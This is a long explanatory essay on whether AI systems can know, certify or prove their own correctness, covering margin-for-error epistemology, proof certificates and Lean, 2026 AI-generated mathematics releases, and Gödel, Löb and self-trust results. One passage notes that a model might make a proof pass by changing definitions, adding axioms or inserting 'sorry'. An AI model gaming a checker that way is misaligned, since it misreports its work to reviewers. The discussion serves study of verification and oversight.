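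Bricker, in *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, considers this a serious problem for the theory. When Lincoln died in 1865, millions of people immediately stopped knowing that he was president, though the news had not yet reached them. Hope and pain don't come and go like this because of distant events. It is also unclear how such a state could affect what people do. The problem is sharper for a computer program, because two copies with the same memory, input and random seed will produce the same next output, even if only one of them knows that its answer is true.

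Williamson's theory explains behaviour better over longer periods. Bricker reports his example of a burglar who knows there is a diamond in a house and will search longer than one who merely believes it. Similarly, a model that knows which file contains a bug will probably still be working on that file an hour later, while one that is mistaken may have found nothing and moved on. But true belief would often explain the difference just as well. Bricker also finds that dropping the truth requirement would not solve the problem, because knowledge depends on the outside world in other ways too.

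Li shows one of these ways by comparing the driver in the district of barn façades with a driver in ordinary countryside. Both see a real barn and believe the same thing about it. If only the second driver knows that it is a barn, and knowing is a mental state, then their minds differ because of buildings that neither is looking at. The same would be true of two models in different offices that both run their tests on working servers, if the other servers in just one of the offices always print "pass". Li suggests that the theory may fit best with the idea that a mind or a knower can extend into its surroundings. On that view, the knower might be the model together with its tools.

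### Margins for error

According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something knows that they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* also gives more careful versions, which require only that the person be in a position to know that they know. These versions allow for people who have never considered whether they know.

Williamson's argument against the principle starts from the fact that people and instruments cannot detect very small differences. Suppose a system estimates the amount of a drug in a patient's blood, and the true value is 100 units. It can know a claim about the value only if the claim would also be true at every value within 10 units of the real one. These 10 units are its margin for error. The strongest thing it knows is therefore that the value lies between 90 and 110. But it does not know that it knows this:

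1. If the value were 105, the system would know only that it lay between 95 and 115.
2. So if the value were 105, the system would not know that it lay between 90 and 110.
3. For all the system knows, the value is 105, because 105 is within 10 units of 100.
4. So, for all the system knows, it does not know that the value lies between 90 and 110.

The same reasoning applies to every value except 100. To know that it knew the range from 90 to 110, the system would have to know that the value was exactly 100.

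The system does know that it knows a wider range, from 80 to 120, assuming that it knows its own margin and can work out the consequences. If the value were 90, the system would know that it lay between 80 and 100, and if it were 110, that it lay between 100 and 120. So at every value from 90 to 110, the system knows at least that the value lies between 80 and 120. Each further level of knowing that it knows widens the range by another 10 units at both ends.

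| What the system has | Narrowest range |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the range | 90–110 |
| Knowledge that it knows the range | 80–120 |
| Knowledge that it knows that it knows the range | 70–130 |
| Ten levels of knowledge | 0–200 |

These ranges centre on a true value that the system doesn't know, which may be puzzling. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* centres them on the estimate instead. In its example, someone counts 350 people in a lecture hall, has a margin for error of 5, and believes that the number lies between 345 and 355. If the count is wrong by 3, she knows only that the number is within 8 of 350. If the count is exactly right, she knows that the number lies between 345 and 355, but the narrowest range that she knows she knows is 340 to 360.

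A system that relied on the KK principle could reason its way to a false conclusion. Suppose it knows its margin, and knows that the drug level is at most 110 units. By the principle, it knows that it knows this. But if the level were 101 or more, the system's margin would include levels above 110, so it would not know that the level was at most 110. It therefore concludes that the level is at most 100. By the same reasoning, it then concludes that the level is at most 90, which is false.

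Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that arguments of this kind confuse different types of knowledge. They think a perceptual estimate needs a margin for error, but knowledge gained by reflecting on the estimate does not. That distinction would stop the reasoning before it reached 90. But the system could still conclude that the level is at most 100 and, by the same argument from below, at least 100. It would then have worked out the exact level from a rough estimate, which seems far too easy. To avoid this, they could deny that a system ever knows its exact margin.

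Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that Williamson's case for margins fails when the quantity has the same value in all the close cases. The answer to an arithmetic problem is such a quantity, so the argument about drug levels does not transfer to it directly. But a model's reliability can vary between close cases. Suppose a model multiplies well up to about eight digits and then gets gradually worse. It might be just reliable enough to know an eight-digit product but not a nine-digit one, and be unable to tell its reliability at eight digits from its reliability at nine.

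### Knowing something when one probably doesn't

A system that knows something without knowing that it knows it might still have good reason to think it knows. Williamson (2013) argues in *Very Improbable Knowing* that it can instead have almost no reason to think so. His example is a dial with one hand and no markings, seen from across a room, but the calculation also works for the drug level.

Suppose the level is a whole number of units, and all levels were equally likely before the test. The system's evidence leaves 21 possibilities, from 90 to 110. The system knows that the level lies between 90 and 110 only if the level is exactly 100. So although the system does know this, the probability that it knows, given its evidence, is only 1/21, or about 5%. In general, the probability is 1/(2*h* + 1), where *h* is the number of steps in the margin. If the level could vary by tenths of a unit,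 *h* would be 100 and the probability would be 1/201, or about 0.5%.

On Williamson's view, the system's evidence includes everything it knows, so the probability on that evidence that the level lies between 90 and 110 is 100%. The probability that the system knows this is lower. The system also knows that the level lies within every wider range, and on its evidence it is more likely to know these.

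| Range that the system knows | Levels at which it would know this | Probability, on its evidence, that it knows this |
|---|---|---|
| 90–110 | 100 only | 5% |
| 88–112 | 98–102 | 24% |
| 85–115 | 95–105 | 52% |
| 80–120 | 90–110 | 100% |

A stricter standard for knowledge doesn't help. With a margin of 20 units, the system would know only that the level lay between 80 and 120, and the probability that it knew this would be 1/41. A real system would also be unsure how wide its margin was. Williamson calculates that if the margin is equally likely to be narrower or wider than its actual width, the probability of knowing the strongest claim is at most one half.

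An older example is a pupil who thinks he is guessing the answers in a history exam. He gets them right because of lessons he has completely forgotten, and some philosophers say that he knows the answers. A language model that gives correct answers with low confidence may be in a similar position. Others would say that neither the pupil nor the model knows the answers. Williamson prefers the dial because the argument doesn't depend on whether someone like the pupil has knowledge.

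### In defence of the KK principle

Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, point out that it is strange to say, "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." If the KK principle is false, some people should be able to say such things sensibly, and a system could coherently report that the drug level lies between 90 and 110 and add that it has no view on whether it knows this.

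Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend the principle by explaining knowledge in terms of normal conditions. Roughly, a system knows something if conditions are normal and, in normal conditions, it would be in its present state only if that thing were true. Suppose the drug sensor reads 100 and is normally wrong by no more than 10 units. If conditions are normal, the system knows that the level is between 90 and 110. Since it would know this whenever it had the same reading in normal conditions, the same definition implies that it also knows that it knows.

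The two sides disagree about how much the system knows when the reading is 100 but the level is really 110. On Salow's model, the system knows less than it would with a perfect reading, because it could easily have been wrong by more. On Stalnaker and Greco's account, it knows just as much if an error of 10 units is normal. Opponents of this account can ask why an error of 10 is normal and an error of 11 is not. If the system could easily have been wrong by 11, it is not obvious that it can know conditions are normal.

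Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. Someone deciding whether to take an address book on holiday might run through her friends' addresses, find that she can recall them all, and conclude that she knows where everyone lives. She reaches this conclusion by thinking about her friends' homes, not about her own mind. Das and Salow describe this as following the rule "If *p*, believe that you know that *p*." A person follows the rule only if she knows that *p*, so following it never leads to a false belief. Someone who merely believes that *p* is only trying to follow it.

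In the obvious objection, Mr Magoo judges the heights of trees and could easily make the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. When he looks at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall and concludes that he knows this. But he could easily have concluded the same about a 98-inch tree, when he would have known only that it was at least 93 inches tall. His belief that he knows therefore seems unsafe.

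Das and Salow reply that the two beliefs have different bases. With the 100-inch tree, Mr Magoo follows the rule, but with the 98-inch tree, he only tries to follow it. They defend this distinction by comparing it with ordinary deduction. Suppose someone sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep had nearly escaped. If it had, someone would have told her falsely that it was still there, and she would have made the same inference. She still knows that there is a sheep or a cow, so the basis of her belief must be deduction from something she knew, not from something she merely believed. They argue that we should treat beliefs about one's own knowledge the same way.

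If they are right, a model could know that it knows an answer by adding "and I know this". Whenever it knew the answer, the addition would be true, and the model would know that it was true. But it would add the same words to its mistakes, so a self-monitoring system would still need another way to catch its errors.

A failure of self-monitoring is also more serious if the KK principle is true. A system that has the concept of knowledge and can use an answer in reasoning then knows the answer only if it is in a position to know that it knows it. If the principle is false, the system may know the answer without being in that position.

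### Relying on a system that cannot certify its knowledge

If Williamson is right, a system can know that its answer is correct even if it cannot know that it knows this. The drug monitor knows that the level lies between 90 and 110. If it also knows that it reported this range, it can deduce that its report is correct, but it cannot know that it has this knowledge. A monitor that had guessed the range could not know that it knows either, so this inability does not show whether a system has knowledge.

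This does little to help a doctor decide whether to act on the report. She wants to rely on the monitor only if it knows the drug level, but it may know the level without being able to tell that it does.

Williamson replies that no interesting standard lets people tell in every case whether they are meeting it. For example, people are not always in a position to know whether they have kept a promise. If the doctor asked for good evidence instead of knowledge, some cases would still be borderline. This is a fair defence of knowledge as a standard, but the doctor could accept it and still prefer a standard that is easier to apply, such as a maximum error rate.

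Williamson also distinguishes complying with a rule from being disposed to comply with it, and thinks we may care more about the disposition. This comes closer to helping the doctor, because whether the monitor tends to report only what it knows will affect its record over many patients, even if it may be unable to tell whether it has knowledge on one occasion.

The doctor could instead insist that the monitor must know that it knows. Salow argues that this would not make its knowledge any better. Suppose the woman who counted 350 people was exactly right, and a trustworthy oracle tells her that her count was not wrong by 1 to 5. She already knew that it was wrong by 5 at most, so she now knows that there are exactly 350 people. With the near misses ruled out, she also knows that she knows this, and so on through as many levels as her trust in the oracle supports. She has the same levels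 of knowledge about the weaker claim that there are at most 355 people. But the oracle gave her no new reason to believe that claim, since it would have told her the same thing if there had been 360.

One could object that the oracle's news should weaken her belief that the number is between 345 and 355, because it rules out many ways the belief could be true and none in which it could be false. To answer this, Salow describes a second oracle, which tells her that she did not overcount and that her count was not off by 1 to 7. On his figures, this news raises the probability that the number is between 345 and 355 from 91.9% to 94.0%, so it gives her no reason to drop the belief.

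Salow makes a similar point about skydiving, which is safe only if both the main parachute and the backup work. Suppose a guardian angel removes every pack in which exactly one parachute is faulty. A diver with two working parachutes is now safe and could not easily have been unsafe. But the angel leaves the packs in which both are faulty, so skydiving is no safer than before. Similarly, an error filter on the drug monitor could catch every small error and miss every large one. The monitor might then come to know that it knew its correct readings, but the errors most dangerous to patients would still get through.

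Someone else may be able to confirm that the monitor knows something when the monitor cannot. Suppose a laboratory technician measures the same blood sample with a margin for error of only 1 unit and so knows that the level lies between 99 and 101. Wherever the level falls in that range, the monitor knows that it lies between 89 and 111, so if the technician knows the monitor's margin, she can know that the monitor knows this. The monitor itself can know only that it knows the level lies between 80 and 120. If she checked some of the monitor's reports this way, the hospital would also learn how often they are wrong.

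## What a system can prove about its answers and about itself

The technician could confirm the monitor's reading because she had a more precise instrument. But a checker much weaker than the system can confirm some answers if the system supplies a certificate for them. Each certificate covers only one answer, and mathematical logic sets strict limits on a system's ability to prove that all its answers are correct.

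### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose a model outputs the statement that 391 is not prime. The factorisation 17 × 23 is a certificate for this statement, because anyone who can multiply can check it. For large numbers, checking factors is much easier than finding them. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using roughly 2,700 core-years of computation (one core-year is a year's work by one processor core). A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. This check works equally well whether the model computed the factors, guessed them or copied them.

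A certificate can prove one claim without proving a closely related one. For example, a completed Sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether finding the answer to such a problem is ever fundamentally harder than checking a certificate.

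Sometimes a little extra output turns a claim that is awkward to check into an easy one. Suppose a program reports that 17 is the greatest common divisor of 391 and 221. Two divisions show that 17 goes into both numbers, but not that nothing larger does. If the program also supplies the numbers 4 and −7, the user can confirm that

4 × 391 − 7 × 221 = 1564 − 1547 = 17.

Any number that divides both 391 and 221 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 17 and cannot be larger than 17.

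Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), with checkers for sorting, greatest common divisors and other problems. A checker in their sense receives a program and one input, and must satisfy two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts its output on this one.
- If the program's output on this input is wrong, the checker rejects it.

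A checker that makes random choices has to meet these conditions only with high probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject the output. Its approval therefore applies only to that output, not to the program as a whole. An answer that passes will be right even if the program that produced it is full of bugs.

Blum and Kannan's checkers may run the program on other inputs and compare the results. Unlike Roxanne, who tests her gauge by reading it, the checker never assumes that any of the program's answers is right, because the second condition has to hold however badly the program behaves. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do much less work of its own than solving the problem would take. This prevents it from recalculating the answer by the same method, which makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistake.

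Mathematical proofs can serve as certificates too, if someone writes them in enough detail for a computer to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular language for this among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of checked mathematics that new proofs can use. In Lean, `example : 23 * 17 = 391 := rfl` is a complete proof. The word `rfl` stands for the claim that the two sides are the same number, and Lean accepts the line after calculating the product. It would reject the same line with 381 in place of 391.

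A model may write a proof by trial and error, submitting attempts until one passes. If the grader sometimes approves wrong answers, the model will eventually submit a mistake that passes. Trial and error is harmless with a sound proof checker, because it never accepts a proof of a false statement, however many attempts the model makes.

### The checker, the hardware and the statement

A checked proof still depends on its trusted base, everything that must be right for the check to mean what it appears to. The first part is the checker. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks every step, so errors in the much larger programs that help people write proofs cannot make a bad proof pass. But the kernel can have errors too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid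 proof, and that there may be more.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers protect against bugs in the kernel by writing versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This matters most for proofs that nobody can read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the code, and said the organisation had "full confidence" in the proof. If the organisation is right, people can now know that the hypothesis is true, although nobody has read the proof from beginning to end.

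The second part of the trusted base is the hardware. The philosopher James Fetzer focused on it in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), a well-known attack on formal methods. He distinguished a program as a piece of mathematics from a program as something that causes a physical machine to act. A proof can establish what the mathematical program does, because an abstract machine behaves as its definition requires. Whether a real chip behaves this way is an empirical question, so Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs. Several prominent computer scientists protested that the journal should never have published the article.

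In 1994, the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor made mistakes in some divisions. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. A flawless proof that a division program was correct would not have prevented this error if the proof assumed that the chip worked.

Fetzer was right that a verified result rests partly on physical evidence. So does a result that a mathematician checks with a pencil, because she relies on her memory and eyesight, which are physical too. His argument refutes the claim that verification makes error impossible, but it counts against knowing the result only if infallibilism is true. The risk of a hardware error is easy to reduce, since anyone can run the checker again on a different kind of computer.

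The third part of the trusted base causes more trouble in practice. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people usually care about a claim in ordinary mathematical language, and someone has to check that the two match. This takes only a glance for the multiplication above, but it may take an expert days for a theorem that relies on dozens of new definitions. To get a proof to pass, a model might also change a definition, add a convenient axiom, or use `sorry`, Lean's keyword for a gap that the author means to fill later.

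### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

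In the first correction, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

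None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean keeps out bad proofs. According to Xena, around 45% of the papers have some Lean code, so any single error was more likely than not to be in a paper without it, even if Lean made no difference. The way Lean works is a stronger reason to trust the checked results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. Infobae reports that he was worried about the unchecked majority, some of which might contain serious errors.

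Lean code in the same folder as a paper does not always prove the paper's main theorem. The Xena post, as quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not even state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main results, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did. This would be like the mistake in the stale test report, where the test had passed for a different function.

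Anyone can find such a mismatch by reading the formal statement, without following the proof. In November, Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically done the necessary tests for this release. Other checking has also been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and that only one of those had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

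The gap between a formal result and its description can be wider in a press release. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported soon afterwards that the 1,147-page proof was still secret, pending a decision by a committee of five physicists. The committee later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the million-dollar Yang–Mills problem explicitly rules out unless the solver also proves further properties. The post does not claim that the Lean proof is wrong. If its argument is right, the announcement was misleading even though the proof is valid.

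### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

Even if the formal statement matches the theorem, the formal proof may not match the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof into Lean, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, which did not show that the original argument was wrong.

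Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point, the paper claims to control a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so the code proves less at this step, using a different calculation. The researchers say the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not say the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs.

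So the system has at least two outputs here, and the certificate supports only one of them. A person who has checked the formal statement can know that the theorem is true. To know that the paper's argument works, they have to read the paper or obtain a translation that follows it step by step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method for producing such translations in Euclidean geometry by splitting a written proof into segments and formalising each one. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants the theorem, but it does matter when mathematicians want to reuse the argument, as they often do.

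Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than any problem a computer could solve, even with the help of an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop). The difficulty comes from resolving ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language. Their result concerns a method that would work for every text, so an expert may still be able to confirm that one particular translation is right.

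### Why a system cannot prove that it is always right

Checking proofs one at a time never shows that every proof the checker might accept is sound. Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb showed why a system cannot prove this about itself, at least if the system is a consistent formal theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that a computer could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction about whole numbers.

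Gödel assigned a number to every sentence and every proof, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. Peano arithmetic can therefore express "there is a proof of *p* in Peano arithmetic", written here as Prov(*p*). It can also express its own consistency, as the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

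Consistency is a low standard, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. A system that wanted to vouch for itself would aim for "whatever I prove is true", or, for each sentence *p*,

Prov(*p*) → *p*.

Replacing Prov with K in Prov(*p*) → *p* gives Axiom T, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem of 1955 shows that a theory can prove Prov(*p*) → *p* about itself only when it already proves *p*. For example, a theory that could prove "if this theory proves that 23 × 17 = 381, then 23 × 17 = 381" could also prove the false equation 23 × 17 = 381.

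The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

1. Suppose the theory proves Prov(*p*) → *p*.
2. Gödel's method provides a sentence *L* that the theory can prove equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *p*".
3. The theory can show that if *L* is provable, so is *p*. A proof of *L* would yield a proof of "if *L* is provable, then *p*". It would also yield a proof that *L* is provable, because the theory can check proofs. Together these give a proof of *p*.
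4. Combining this with the first step, the theory proves "if *L* is provable, then *p*".
5. That sentence is equivalent to *L*, so the theory has now proved *L*.
6. Since it can check this proof, it also proves that *L* is provable.
7. From the fourth and sixth steps, it proves *p*.

Gödel's second theorem follows when *p* is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that 0 = 1 has no proof, so the theory is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1. A theory that proved Prov(*p*) → *p* for every sentence *p* would prove every sentence.

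If a theory of the kind Gödel described ever proved its own consistency, the proof would be conclusive evidence that the theory was inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

A stronger theory can prove the consistency of a theory that cannot prove its own. Standard set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who demands a proof at every stage faces the same regress as someone who wants a second gauge to test the first. Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic for other reasons, such as their understanding of what its axioms mean. As Alston's distinction suggests, they can be justified in relying on it without a proof that it is reliable.

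The two theorems apply directly to the logic of a proof checker such as Lean's, which is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. They don't apply directly to a language model, because its answers need not follow from any fixed axioms and may contradict each other.

### A program that the system cannot judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a related result that does not require the system to be a formal theory. Their system *A* can be any computer program, including a language model. It receives another program and replies that the program is "well-behaved", which means that it stops on every input, that it is "not well-behaved", or that it doesn't know. They define three properties:

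- *A* is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain whenever it likes, but if it has any chance at all of giving an answer, that answer must be correct.
- A group of people trust *A* if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- *A* is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, *A* has some chance of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three. In the simplest version, *A* always replies, and it always gives the same reply to the same question. They construct a program that runs *A* on the program's own text. If *A* replies "well-behaved", the program loops forever. If *A* gives any other reply, the program stops.

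| *A*'s reply | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Runs for ever | *A* has made a false claim |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | *A* has made a false claim |
| "Don't know" | Stops | *A* has made no claim |

An accurate *A* therefore has to abstain, and the program stops. Someone who trusts *A* to be accurate can infer in a few lines that it won't reply "well-behaved" and so the program stops, which solves a problem that *A* cannot solve.

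The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run for ever. In this version, instead of running *A*, the program receives an input program and a supposed record of *A*'s working on it, and checks that *A* could have taken every step in the record. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", the program runs the input program and returns a different output. Given its own text and such a record, it would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. So if *A* is accurate, no genuine record can end with *A* judging this program "well-behaved".

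*A* can follow the person's reasoning far enough to prove "*if* I am accurate, this program stops". But it cannot drop the "if" and answer "well-behaved", because the program would then run for ever. A system that acted on the assumption that it was accurate would make itself inaccurate. The person can safely assume that *A* is accurate because the program doesn't depend on what the person concludes.

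This also weakens the comparison with humans. The person's proof that the program stops assumes that *A* is accurate, which nobody has proved. If *A* could give conditional answers, it could offer the same conditional proof. People also have similar blind spots. The philosopher John Lucas had used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass machines, and in 1962 C. H. Whiteley pointed out that Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everybody else can see that it is true. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not defending Lucas's conclusion and aim only to show that people who trust an accurate system can solve some problems that the system cannot.

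Developers could train a new version of *A* to recognise the program and answer correctly, since the program calls only the old version. But the same construction produces another program that calls the new version. Each system therefore fails on some program that other systems may answer correctly.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks and properties of programs, such as whether a program will ever enter a state its designers defined as harmful. They also prove a version with a time limit of *T* steps, where running the program for that long would settle the question. For any *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within *T* steps, but an accurate system has to reply "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for almost *T* steps. If *T* is a trillion, a person who trusts the system can settle the question with a few lines of reasoning,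 while the system needs about a trillion steps.

### What changes if the system may sometimes be wrong

The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that a system make no false claims. Suppose a system classified a million ordinary programs correctly and erred only on the one built to defeat it. It would not be accurate by this definition, though its error rate would be about one in a million. A reliabilist would have no reason to deny that its other verdicts were justified, and those verdicts might well be safe too.

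A language model that samples its words at random could hardly meet the strict definition of accuracy. At normal settings, it has at least a tiny chance of producing almost any short reply, including a wrong one, so the definition counts it as inaccurate even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to make a mistake. The theorem is more relevant to a system that releases an answer only after a strict check, such as a proof.

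Panigrahy and Sharan offer a weaker requirement, which they call calibration. If *A* replies "halts" about a program with probability *p* above zero, then the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same goes for "does not halt". So if *A* says "halts" 60% of the time, the program must halt between 35% and 85% of the time. They prove that for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but on which *A* always abstains. The proof again builds a program that consults *A*, but now the program has to estimate how likely *A* is to give a particular answer.

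The requirement is strict even with a tolerance of 0.25, because it applies to every program separately. Researchers measure calibration in language models as an average over many questions. A system could be badly wrong about one strange program and still score almost perfectly on that measure, so the theorem does not limit average calibration.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs that call the system judging them may not be far-fetched once systems are general enough. For example, a model that reviews software might receive a program that sends its own code to the same model for approval. The model could still get most such cases right, because few programmers would write software that does the opposite of what the model predicts.

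### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. In papers from the 1990s onwards, the logician Dan Willard constructed weaker theories that are consistent and prove their own consistency. A typical one has subtraction and division as its basic operations and expresses multiplication through division. It can prove that 23 × 17 = 391 by proving that 391 ÷ 17 = 23, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

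This gap blocks Gödel's argument, which uses numbers that stand for sentences about other sentences. These numbers quickly become enormous, and the argument fails in a theory that cannot prove they always exist. Willard's theories can still define what a proof is, so they can express their own consistency.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency by citing an axiom that he added to say so. This proof isn't evidence that they are consistent, because an inconsistent theory could contain the same axiom. The real reason to believe they are consistent is Willard's own argument, which uses stronger mathematics from outside the theories. They do show that a theory can include an axiom asserting its own consistency and still be consistent, but they are too weak for most of the mathematics that people want to check.

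Nik Weaver keeps the full strength of arithmetic and changes what the system proves about itself. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) adds to Peano arithmetic a predicate meaning roughly "there is a warrant for asserting this". The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which is close to the general claim that Löb's theorem seemed to rule out. It avoids conflict with the theorem because it has no general law that whatever is assertible is true. With such a law, it could infer "*p* is assertible" from "*p* is provable", and then infer *p*, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement.

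Weaver applies this to puzzles about agents that may act only when they have proved that some condition holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one in 2013. Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it seems to need to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same theory, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. The system could approve a successor with a weaker theory, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the last.

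On Weaver's approach, the agent's rule would require only that an action's safety be assertible. The system can then show in advance that its successor will follow the rule, because it can prove that everything the successor proves is assertible. This is not enough if the rule is meant to protect the people who live with the successor, because the system has not proved that an action is safe whenever its safety is assertible.

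### Trusting one's later beliefs

Probability offers another way round. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it computes for longer. For example, a sensible algorithm should give "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7" a probability of about 10% until it can calculate the digit.

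The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market. Each sentence is a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. A logical inductor is any algorithm whose prices don't allow any efficiently computable trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices were always wrong in some simple pattern, a strategy could keep profiting by betting against it, so a logical inductor must eventually correct the pattern.

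One result is a theorem about self-trust. Let P*ₙ*(*p*) be the probability that the inductor gives to *p* on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. Then, as *n* grows, roughly

P*ₙ*(*p* | P*ₘ*(*p*) > *q*) ≥ *q*.

The inductor gives *p* a probability of at least about *q* today, on the assumption that it will later give *p* a probability above *q*. For example, if it assumes that next month it will be more than 90% sure that the digit is 7, then under that assumption it is already about 90% sure. The exact theorem replaces "above *q*" with a slightly blurred threshold, because a sharp one would allow paradoxes.

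The inductor can also handle questions designed to defeat it. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 50% today. A probability of 20% would make the sentence true, and 80% would make it false. Given one such sentence each day, the inductor's probabilities approach 50%. Panigrahy and Sharan's accurate system has to abstain in a similar situation, while the inductor can give a probability close to 50%.

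This is real but limited self-trust. The theorem guarantees only that the inductor's trust in its later beliefs will be good in the long run, and gives no date by which this will happen. The algorithm in the paper is also far too slow to use. And although the inductor trusts its later probabilities about particular sentences, it can still expect many of them to mislead.

The inductor also never becomes certain that the theory it reasons from is consistent. If that theory is Peano arithmetic, the inductor becomes almost certain that there is no proof of a contradiction shorter than a million steps, or any other length it can specify. But another theorem shows that it keeps some doubt, even in the limit, about any sentence the theory does not prove. Gödel's theorem implies that one such sentence is the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction, however long.

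### Every instance but not the generalisation

Peano arithmetic has the same pattern, without probabilities. If it is consistent, it can prove for each individual number that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, because decoding a number and checking each step is a finite calculation. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove the single sentence that no number encodes such a proof.

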